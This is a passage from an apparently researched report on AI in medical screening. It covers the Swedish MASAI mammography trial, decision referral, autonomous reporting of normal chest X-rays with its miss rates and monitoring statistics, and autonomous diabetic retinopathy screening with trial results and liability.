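The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on what the extra cancers found at screening were. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 for the AI group and 262 out of 355 for the control group.

Random assignment should have produced two groups with roughly the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Chance may account for some of these, though it would rarely produce so large a gap alone. Others are probably cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next round, when they might have been harder to treat. The rest may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. Finding one only harms her, through unnecessary surgery or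 radiotherapy, but it raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one. Excluding all 65 as overdiagnosed, which is surely too pessimistic, would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 273 out of 355, or 77%, only three points above the control group's.

Hernström and colleagues examined the types of cancer for signs of overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 in situ. The least aggressive grade of in situ cancer in the milk ducts, which is most likely to be harmless, didn't increase (three cases in each group), while the most aggressive grade rose from 20 to 32. Among invasive cancers, the fast-growing triple-negative type rose from 6 to 16. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, takes the mix of cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

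Grade I cancers, the slowest-growing kind, rose from 67 to 100 and accounted for 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers. Some of the women with these slow-growing cancers may have gained little from an earlier diagnosis.

The number of large tumours is a better early sign of benefit, because screening that catches cancers sooner should leave fewer to grow. Including cancers found between screenings, there were 82 tumours over 2 cm in the AI group and 96 in the control group. The difference is encouraging, but it could again be due to chance.

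The next screening round should be more informative. If AI mostly led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should find fewer cancers in that round among the women who had AI-supported screening, because they will already have found some. If the extra cancers were mostly harmless, the number should drop little or not at all. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study that round, including the number of advanced cancers. Only much longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die.

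### Which part of the AI support helped

Unlike those in the control group, radiologists in the AI group knew each woman's risk score, saw marks on suspicious areas, had instructions to recall the riskiest women, and read most mammograms alone. The trial can't separate the effects of these differences.

Having one radiologist read most mammograms is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found. Lång and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading, so the information from the AI presumably had to make up for that loss. Most of the cancers in the AI group (85% among the first 40,000 women) were also found on mammograms with a score of 10, which two radiologists read, as in the control group. The most likely explanation is that triage reduced the radiologists' workload and the scores, marks and instructions helped them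 find more cancers. The team is now running the AI on the control group's mammograms, which should show whether radiologists with AI did better specifically on high-scoring mammograms.

This success seems to conflict with the chest X-ray experiment, in which AI advice didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. The Swedish team deliberately used the advice to shift radiologists' judgment. They expected radiologists to search harder when they knew the chance of cancer was one in 14 than when it was one in 5,000, and to be less inclined to recall a low-risk woman over something trivial. The AI also marked locations that radiologists could check, and the marks appeared only after they had looked for themselves. The radiologists also learned what happened to the women they recalled, whereas the chest X-ray participants had no feedback.

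Radiologists may have improved with practice. With AI, they found 20% more cancers among the first 80,000 women in the trial and 29% more in the whole trial, so the advantage was larger among later participants. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to trust the AI, but the numbers are small enough that the later improvement could be due to chance.

How a screening programme uses AI may matter as much as which AI it buys. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised cancer detection by about 4%, and radiologists recalled few of the women flagged only by the AI. In AI-STREAM, a South Korean study in which one radiologist reads each mammogram, adding AI raised detection by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pools these two studies with MASAI but advises against using the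 pooled result because the three tested different things.

MASAI tested one version of one AI product with one make of mammography machine. Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, read the mammograms at a single unit. They recalled about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. In a programme that recalls five times as many, the AI's warnings might lead to many more unnecessary tests, or its low scores might prevent some.

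### Live use in Germany and the idea of decision referral

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in the German screening programme. Radiologists could choose whether to read a mammogram with AI-supported software. The software labelled mammograms as normal when it rated cancer very unlikely. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software rated highly suspicious, it showed her the area and prompted her to reconsider.

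Radiologists in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The recall rate was nearly twice Sweden's, so AI can evidently help in a programme that recalls more women. But PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists may have used the AI more on some kinds of mammogram than on others, and statistical adjustment can't fully rule this out. PRAIM supports the claim that AI helps to find cancers, but it doesn't test whether one radiologist is enough, because two still read every mammogram.

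The German software grew out of an approach called decision referral, which sends each case to whichever reader is more reliable on it. The AI decides the cases in which it is confident, at both ends of its scale, and refers the uncertain ones to a radiologist. It is a form of delegation rule, and it avoids part of the loss that occurs when AI can only clear scans. An invented example with 10,000 women shows how:

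| AI's view | Women | Cancers | Radiologist alone finds | Decision referral finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 3,900 | 29 | 21 | 21 |
| Confidently suspicious | 100 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 60 | 48 | 51 |

Screening misses one cancer because the AI clears some women on its own, but finds four others because the AI recalls women whom the radiologist would have cleared. The radiologist reads 3,900 mammograms instead of 10,000. However, all 70 healthy women in the "suspicious" row have further tests.

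PRAIM used AI cautiously, only to make suggestions. The Swedish data give some idea of what would happen if the AI made the decisions. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the system flagged 490 as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Automatic recall would have added the other 301. Some of these women may have had a cancer that the radiologists dismissed, but most probably didn't. Since the AI group had only 617 false alarms in total, recalling them all could have raised that number by nearly half.

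Automation looks much more attractive for low scores. If the AI had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7, it would have missed six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. Radiologists would have avoided about 250 false alarms and about two-thirds of the remaining readings. But some of those false alarms were recalls for a lump or another symptom, and those women would still need to see a clinician.

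Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a similar calculation on 30,724 stored Norwegian examinations. AI triage could have cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In a programme with two readers, cutting readings by more than 50% means that no radiologist looks at some of the images. MASAI didn't test this arrangement, which has gone further with normal chest X-rays. In the press release that ecancer reprints, Gommers says the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists.

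### What screening programmes have decided

Each Swedish region decides whether to use AI-supported screening, and many have started, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Lång expects more to follow, since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems.

Denmark also uses AI in live screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after AI was introduced there, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists' workload fell by a third. The figures come from different periods, so other changes may have contributed, but the results for detection and workload agree with MASAI's.

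The UK chose to run its own trial first. In February 2025 the government announced that nearly 700,000 women would take part in a test of whether one specialist with AI could safely do the work of two. In the US there is usually no second reader for AI to replace, and some proposals there would have AI do the first reading alone.

### What the remaining radiologist does

In the Swedish arrangement, a radiologist still reads every mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman, but for about 92% of women no second radiologist checks that reading. If the radiologist misses a cancer that the AI also scored low, nobody will look again until the next screening round or until the woman notices a lump.

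Reading alone is mostly monotonous. At 50 mammograms an hour, a radiologist reading only those with scores of 1 to 7 would find one cancer in about 100 hours. She also knows from the score that each mammogram almost certainly shows no cancer. The trial's designers wanted that knowledge to reduce false alarms, but it could also make her less attentive. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the AI once they believe it is safe, which a 20-month trial might not reveal.

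When the AI gives its strongest warning, the radiologist's main job is to reject its mistakes. Over the whole trial, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with this warning, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Rejecting the others kept false alarms level, and it takes experience. Lång and colleagues think programmes will probably have to revise the qualifications for reading alone, and less experienced radiologists might not reproduce the trial's results.

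Someone also has to oversee the software and choose who gets a second reading. The manufacturer had calibrated the scores so that about 10% of women would get a 10, but in Sweden only 7.2% did, so fewer women than planned had two readers. New versions of the software can change the scores again. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version from the trial with a newer one, which gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers. Lång's team is storing the trial's mammograms so that it can run later versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. That will show how the software has changed, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

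## Normal chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Some chest X-ray software reports the easiest cases autonomously. When it rates an X-ray as almost certainly normal, it issues the report itself, and it leaves the others to a radiologist. Hospitals are interested mainly because they are short of radiologists. In the UK, about 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

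### How the software decides which X-rays to clear

The best-known product, ChestLink, comes from the Lithuanian company Oxipit and received European clearance in March 2022. It reports only on frontal X-rays of standing adults. Oxipit tuned it heavily towards sensitivity, so it leaves nearly every abnormal X-ray to a radiologist. How much work it saves depends on its specificity, the share of normal X-rays it clears. In Oxipit's own tests on about a million X-rays, ChestLink cleared 10% to 55% of the normal ones, depending on the dataset (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022, *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*).

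*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when a hospital changes the threshold. The study used a different product, which gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. The team defined "normality" as 100 minus the highest of the ten scores, so a single high score was enough to send the X-ray to a radiologist. They tested two thresholds on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, with three chest radiologists setting the reference standard.

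| | Cautious threshold | Maker's default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays cleared | 314 | 753 |
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
| Finding of no clinical importance | 45 | 202 |
| Relevant finding, not urgent | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction in chest X-rays to report | 15% | 36% |

The default threshold clears 439 more X-rays than the cautious one, and 24 of those (one in 18) have an urgent finding. Among the 314 that the cautious threshold clears, one in 79 has an urgent finding. The cautious threshold clears only the X-rays the AI rates most likely to be normal, so each further cut in workload leads to more missed disease than the one before.

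At the cautious threshold, the AI missed four urgent findings. One was a lump that earlier scans had shown to be a harmless lymph node, and another was a real mass at the root of the lung. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect the AI missed the mass because none of its ten scores covers that area properly. A "normal" result from this kind of software means only that it detected none of the abnormalities it scores.

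### Where the software works alone

European clearance lets a company sell such a product, but other laws can require a doctor to check the report. Nash and colleagues write that autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK because the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* reports that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has tested ChestLink on about 20,000 of its own X-rays, but that a physician still validates the results because Dutch and European law currently requires it. In Norway, the Vestre Viken hospitals began a pilot in 2025 in which ChestLink drafts reports on normal X-rays for radiologists to check. Oxipit (2025) reports that the hospitals hope to drop this check later.

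The medical imaging company Sectra agreed in 2026 to buy Oxipit. Sectra's product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, offers ChestLink for signing off normal X-rays without a radiologist, and recommends this for hospitals that already use ChestLink with a radiologist. But *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) concludes that nobody has deployed autonomous reporting on the scale its proponents describe. New hospital projects often use AI only for advice. For example, Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), part of England's National Health Service (NHS), announced in August that it had introduced a chest X-ray AI for decision support only.

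Moscow is the main exception. Its public clinics take about two million chest X-rays a year, mostly as check-ups, and AI has sorted them since May 2024. Reports on normal X-rays go straight into the patient's record, and a radiologist reports on the rest within 24 hours, according to HealthManagement (2026). When the city announced the scheme, it promised that radiologists would check the AI's reports within 48 hours until September 2024, according to India Education Diary's *Moscow Outpatient Departments to Implement AI X-ray Interpretation*. It said it would then consider making the scheme permanent without that check.

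HealthManagement's account describes no such check today. However, Vasilev and colleagues, at Moscow's own radiology centre, wrote in 2025 that the next step was to update the regulations and make autonomous use legitimate (*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*). So it is uncertain how many people in Moscow now get a report on an X-ray that no doctor has looked at.

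### A Danish comparison with radiologists' reports

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Chest radiologists who couldn't see the AI's answers set the reference standard. The team then scored the AI and the hospital radiologists' original reports against it.

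| | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays caught | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Critical X-rays caught | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |

The AI correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 28%. These made up only 7.8% of all the X-rays, because most were abnormal. Among outpatients, who tend to be healthier, the AI correctly cleared 11.6% of all X-rays, according to AuntMinnie.

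The AI flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, but it did so by passing 1,399 of all 1,529 X-rays to a radiologist, including 309 normal ones. Of the 130 it would have cleared, ten (one in 13) were abnormal, though only one of the ten was critical. The radiologists' 72.3% may also understate their performance, since a radiologist who notices a trivial abnormality can reasonably leave it out of the report.

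The comparison doesn't show a gain for patients. An AI that only clears scans can't find disease that the radiologist misses, so at best it saves time without missing anything the radiologist would have found.

### Counting the misses in larger studies

Larger studies give a better idea of how often such software clears someone who is ill. A UK study compared ChestLink with 82,761 clinical reports, of which 37,048 were normal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of those, and the research team judged 15 of the abnormalities clinically significant, or about one for every 650 X-rays cleared.

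A silent trial comes closer to real use. The software runs on new X-rays as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees its output, so its mistakes can't hurt anyone. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long silent trial of a product called Annalise CXR at five NHS hospital sites. The software analysed 63,083 X-rays and classified 12,422 of them, about 20%, as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses.

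Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But that total includes X-rays the AI didn't clear, and so couldn't have wrongly cleared. Among the 12,422 it did clear, the miss rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, which is the rate that matters to a patient given an all-clear by the AI.

Most of the 31 misses involved lesions that were subtle or overlapped other structures, which radiologists also find hard to detect. Another 412 apparent errors would have made the AI look far worse, but the reviewers discarded them because the program that sorted the radiologists' written reports into normal and abnormal had mislabelled those reports.

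Keski-Filppula and colleagues, one of whom works for Oxipit, tested ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland. It correctly cleared 1,692. The radiologists' original reports had disagreed with the AI in 156 cases, but two senior radiologists decided that 147 didn't matter, for instance because the finding was a healed rib fracture. The other nine were counted as missed abnormalities: four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint patches in the lung and one small collection of fluid. Under a stricter definition of "normal", the same software would have had many more misses. Nash and colleagues point out that the profession has no agreed definition, and they want one before any hospital uses such a system.

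These studies counted a miss only when the AI and the original report disagreed. If both overlooked a tumour, the AI's answer counted as correct, so more ill people got an all-clear than the figures show. These cases aren't an argument for keeping the radiologist, though, since the radiologist missed them too.

The largest numbers come from Moscow, where AI products sorted 575,549 check-up X-rays between May and September 2024 and cleared 315,491 of them. Experts found 411 misses among the cleared X-rays, of which 290 were clinically significant, or about one in 1,090 cleared. Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) report in *The Feasibility of Double Automated Reading of Chest Radiographic Screening Results* that in 266 cases the AI overlooked a cloudy area or a spot in the lung, which can be a sign of pneumonia, tuberculosis or cancer. Most of the missed spots were faint and under 10 mm,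 but in one 48-year-old man the AI missed an irregular shadow 38 mm across.

### Why the results differ so much between settings

Much of the variation comes from how common disease is. Suppose each setting takes 10,000 X-rays, and in every setting the AI refers 99% of abnormal X-rays to a radiologist and clears 40% of normal ones.

| Setting | Abnormal X-rays | Cleared in total | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Misses among cleared |
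|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 7,000 | 1,270 | 70 | 1 in 18 |
| Primary care | 5,000 | 2,050 | 50 | 1 in 41 |
| Check-ups | 200 | 3,922 | 2 | 1 in 1,961 |

In the check-up programme, the AI saves three times as much work as in the hospital, and its all-clear is about 100 times more reliable. Check-ups are therefore the natural place to start, but a good result there is weak evidence that the AI would do well in an emergency department.

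A bad system can also look good when disease is rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, including one of about a million X-rays in India. By the review's reconstruction, about 3,000 of those X-rays were abnormal, and the AI missed a third of them. But it cleared so many healthy people that only about one in 1,000 cleared X-rays was abnormal, a slightly worse rate than Moscow's.

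The review finds that the type of population, general or hospital, accounts for the differences in accuracy between studies. That fits the arithmetic, but the review's figures need careful reading. The review comes from the Moscow centre and reports no false alarms for the Moscow programme, which would mean that all of the roughly 260,000 X-rays passed to radiologists were abnormal. Moscow does count old scars and age-related changes as "not normal", but a perfect record on that many X-rays is hard to believe. The review also lists the Danish study as clearing 28% of X-rays and Moscow as clearing 54.8%, but the Danish figure is a share of normal X-rays and the Moscow figure is a share of all X-rays.

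The share of normal X-rays that AI can clear also depends on the product and the threshold. Schalekamp and colleagues' cautious threshold cleared 53% of the normal X-rays, nearly twice the Danish figure, although about the same share of patients had normal X-rays in both studies. A later Danish study tested several thresholds on 1,961 patients. The AI cleared between 24.5 and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays while flagging at least 98% of the others, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*. A 67-year-old woman in the study had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, and the AI cleared her X-ray at the 98% setting but not at 99%.

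### What the steward does

The steward, the expert who oversees the software, first decides which patients are eligible and where to set the threshold. Setting the threshold is a medical decision about how many missed findings to accept for a given saving in work. The maker's default may suit a different purpose, as it did in the Dutch study. Leiden is considering a slightly lower sensitivity, which could allow the software to clear many more X-rays, and is using past cases to work out how many more findings it would miss.

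She then tests the software on local X-rays before anyone relies on it. Oxipit starts each installation by running ChestLink on the hospital's past X-rays and reports, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many X-rays it could clear. A silent trial on new X-rays should follow, because the archive won't reveal problems the software has with current scanners or patients.

After launch, the software can get worse without anyone changing it. Nash and colleagues call this drift, and it can happen when the hospital buys new X-ray machines, the mix of patients shifts or reporting standards change. Hospitals ordinarily discover errors when a second radiologist disagrees with an earlier report, but an X-ray cleared by the software has no radiologist's report to disagree with. Hospitals can't rely on complaints either, because staff seldom report faults in medical devices. Nash and colleagues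 propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. This would also help radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like, which they may lose if they see only abnormal X-rays.

The share of X-rays that the AI clears is an easier signal to monitor. ChestLink gives users daily summaries of its autonomous reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. If that share jumps from 20 to 30% in a week, the steward should find out why. A steady share is only weak evidence that the AI is working properly, because it could still be clearing the wrong X-rays.

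Bazhin and colleagues want contracts that let a hospital suspend an AI product when its quality falls and replace it with another without interrupting the service. The supplier would also face financial penalties.

They also tested whether a second AI could do some of the checking. Re-reading by a different product caught 130 of the 411 X-rays that the first had wrongly cleared. One product caught about 36% of the misses it was given, while another caught none of its 53. The makers had set all of these products to miss almost nothing, so a second product would have caught far more if the errors were independent. Evidently, the products tend to miss the same faint abnormalities. Requiring two AIs to agree would also mean clearing 15 to 20% fewer X-rays.

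### How many cleared X-rays to re-read

Suppose a steward wants to show that the AI misses something important in fewer than one in 1,000 of the X-rays it clears. She re-reads a random sample and finds no misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* X-rays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with her result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

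(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 X-rays with no misses, she can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, she needs about 3,000.

Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and ChestLink can clear 15 to 20% of them, or roughly 3,500 to 4,600. A clean sample of 3,000 would be most of a year's cleared X-rays. Leiden says a chest X-ray takes three to four minutes to read, so re-reading the sample would take 150 to 200 hours and use up most of the time the AI had saved. Moscow clears about a million X-rays a year, so the same sample would be 0.3% of them.

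Three thousand is also an optimistic number:

- One miss in the sample raises the requirement to about 4,700 X-rays. Even if the true rate is one in 2,000, twice as good as required, a sample of 3,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no misses.
- The radiologist who re-reads the X-rays can miss things too. If she catches three-quarters of the AI's misses, she needs 4,000 clean X-rays instead of 3,000.
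- A low miss rate isn't enough by itself, as the Indian study shows. The steward also has to compare the misses with the amount of disease that radiologists find in the X-rays the AI keeps.

Drift is even harder to detect this way. Suppose the AI misses one in 400, as in the British silent trial, and the steward re-reads 250 cleared X-rays a month. She should find about two misses a quarter. If the miss rate doubles, she should find about four, but she would find four or more in about one in every eight quarters even if the rate had not changed. A small hospital can't monitor such a system by itself. Hospitals that use the same product and threshold could pool their samples, but this could hide a fault at one site, such as a badly adjusted X-ray machine.

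### The missed case that nobody sees

The main objection to autonomous reports is that if the AI misses a disease such as early lung cancer, the patient gets an all-clear within minutes and no radiologist opens the image unless the patient comes back. The AI also reads the X-ray without the doctor's reason for ordering it. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who had read the request could recommend one.

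Nash and colleagues and Bazhin and colleagues both propose letting the treating doctor ask for a radiologist whenever the AI's report doesn't fit the patient. This is part of the answer, but it gives the doctor more of the interpretive work, and she will only ask if something seems wrong. It may not reassure patients either. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

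Supporters reply that the AI should be compared with radiologists as they actually work, and that radiologists make mistakes and are often late. In the Danish study, radiologists' reports missed 39 of 597 critical X-rays and the AI missed one of 617. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports a debate in which a chest radiologist observed that no pathologist re-verifies an automated white blood cell count. But a laboratory can test its counter on a sample with a known count. A steward can't test the AI in quite the same way, because running it on a fixed set of old X-rays would reveal a change in the software but not in the patients.

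The reply is right that perfection is the wrong standard, but the Danish figures support its case less than they seem to. Radiologists would still read most of the 39 critical X-rays they missed under the new system. In the later Danish study, the AI had fewer critical misses than radiologists at the tested thresholds, but its mistakes were more serious on average. Louis Plesner, who led both studies, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. He concludes that an AI has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the current standard of care.

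The stronger argument is therefore that automation could reduce delay. When an X-ray showing a cancer waits 30 days for a radiologist, clearing the normal ones from the queue could get it read sooner. How much sooner is uncertain, because normal X-rays are the quickest to read. Schalekamp and colleagues warn that removing 15% of the X-rays would save less than 15% of the reading time. None of the studies discussed here has measured whether patients with abnormal X-rays get treatment earlier as a result.

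A hospital could also send out the AI's normal report at once and have a radiologist read the X-ray later, as Moscow promised to do in the first months. Patients would get a quick answer and the radiologist could still correct it, but the hospital wouldn't save any reading time.

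## Diabetic eye screening with no specialist reading the images

Autonomous chest X-ray software reports only the images it rates as almost certainly normal, and a radiologist reads the rest. In diabetic eye screening, software can report on both healthy and diseased eyes without a specialist reading the images. An eye specialist sees only the patients it refers.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness, but treatment usually preserves sight if doctors find it early. People with diabetes should have their eyes checked regularly, typically once a year. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, about 67% do so in high-income countries and 39% in poorer ones.

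In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, renamed it LumineticsCore in 2023. A staff member at a primary-care clinic takes two photographs of each retina and sends them to the software, which checks their quality and returns one of two results. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* describes these as "more than mild" retinopathy, which needs a referral, and a negative result, after which the patient should come back in 12 months.

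"More than mild" means damage at or above a set level on a standard scale, or swelling in the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. US ophthalmologists recommend only yearly checks for patients below that threshold and closer follow-up or treatment for those above it.

### The trial behind the authorisation

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten US primary-care sites. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no known retinopathy and no symptoms such as blurred vision. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and were given four hours of training. If three attempts didn't produce usable images, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times.

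A certified photographer then took a more thorough set of images with a different camera. These included stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina and an OCT scan, which measures retinal thickness and so reveals swelling. Readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades images for major trials of diabetic eye disease, used these images to set the reference standard without seeing the AI's results.

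| | More than mild retinopathy | None or mild |
|---|---|---|
| AI refers the patient | 173 | 65 |
| AI result is negative | 25 | 556 |

The AI's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. The table gives 87.4% and 89.5%, but the official figures come from a statistical model that corrects specificity for the extra high-risk patients the team recruited partway through to find enough disease. The AI produced a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 patients whom the reading centre could grade. Ten of the other 33 had more than mild retinopathy, so a clinic can't treat a missing AI result as a negative one.

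The trial's results exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. But the statistical test only tested whether the true sensitivity was above 75% and the true specificity above 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Experts there had set the reference standard from the same images the AI read, so disease that didn't show in those images couldn't count as a miss. Abràmoff and colleagues also blame the drop on less skilled photography and a less selective mix of patients. They cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had a sensitivity of only 33 to 73% on the same scale, but those doctors saw different patients. Abràmoff founded the company, which also paid for the trial, though an outside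 firm locked the software and held the results until the end.

### Why the FDA tolerated the misses

Of the 581 people with a negative result, 25 (one in 23) had more than mild retinopathy. That is a much higher rate than in the year-long British test of chest X-ray software, where about one in 400 cleared X-rays had a significant miss. But nearly all the disease the eye software missed was at the lowest level that called for a referral. It flagged everyone with more severe damage, including all 16 people with the most advanced form. It did less well on swelling, missing 3 of the 19 people whose OCT scan showed it at the centre of the retina.

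In its decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA argues that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a repeat test would probably catch a missed case in time. It adds that patients should still see an eye specialist every year. That visit is a weak safeguard. The software exists because so many patients miss it, and a negative result might make them even less likely to go.

The annual visit matters more for other diseases, because the software checks only for retinopathy. The reading centre noticed signs of possible glaucoma in 11 patients, and the AI gave six of them a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. An ophthalmologist examining them could have followed up on those signs.

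### Whether a same-day result gets patients to a specialist

Finding retinopathy helps only if the patient then gets treatment. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral with advice on why eye exams matter. Within six months, all 81 in the AI group had had an exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the other group. The gain is large, but doing the exam where the patients already were nearly guaranteed it.

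The trial's reported rates of follow-up with a specialist, 64% in the AI group and 22% in the control group, describe different kinds of patients. The 64% is 16 of the 25 people who had just learned that their result was abnormal. The 22% is the same 18 of 82 who went for a routine exam, none of whom had retinopathy. Counting everyone in the trial, about one in five people in each group saw a specialist, so the AI mainly changed which patients went.

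Many of those visits were probably unnecessary too. Compared with a retina specialist's review of the same photographs, the AI had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 abnormal results were false alarms.

A trial in Tanzania is a fairer comparison because it measured attendance among people with referable disease in both groups. It included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, from the International Centre for Eye Health in London. Among those who needed a specialist, 35.9% of the AI group attended within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard screening group. The AI group also went sooner, after 10.9 days on average instead of 36.9.

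The AI group got an immediate result and counselling in person. The others got both by phone, typically two to four weeks later according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. The trial therefore shows the combined effect of AI grading, immediate results and in-person counselling. A human grader who could give results on the spot might achieve much the same, but few clinics in the region have one. Even with the AI, nearly two-thirds of the people who needed a specialist didn't see one within eight weeks.

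The effect was smaller in Rwanda. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a trial with 275 patients whom an AI had flagged for referral. Of those who got their results immediately, 51.5% went to a specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. The difference was barely statistically significant. These trials support the claim that quick results bring more patients to a specialist, but they didn't measure how many people kept their sight.

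### Who answers for a wrong result

A primary-care doctor usually isn't trained to read a retina, so she has no practical way to check the software's result, whereas a radiologist who gets AI advice can look at the scan herself. Abràmoff told Robeznieks, in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, that a doctor who uses the system is outsourcing the decision, and that the AI's creator should therefore be liable for its performance.

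His company took that position early. Digital Diagnostics' *Company Overview* states that the firm "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, adopted a similar policy in 2019. The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in health care* states that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and "must accept this liability", including through insurance and their agreements with users. As a professional body's policy, it doesn't bind courts or companies.

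The company's promise also has limits. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, it reimburses a clinic for damages caused by the algorithm's errors if the clinic used the device exactly as the FDA label prescribes. On those terms, responsibility would probably divide like this:

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| The software missed retinopathy in good photographs of an eligible adult | Maker |
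| The clinic tested a 16-year-old, or someone already diagnosed | Clinic |
| The software couldn't read the photographs and nobody referred the patient | Clinic |
| The software called for a referral and nobody arranged it | Clinic |

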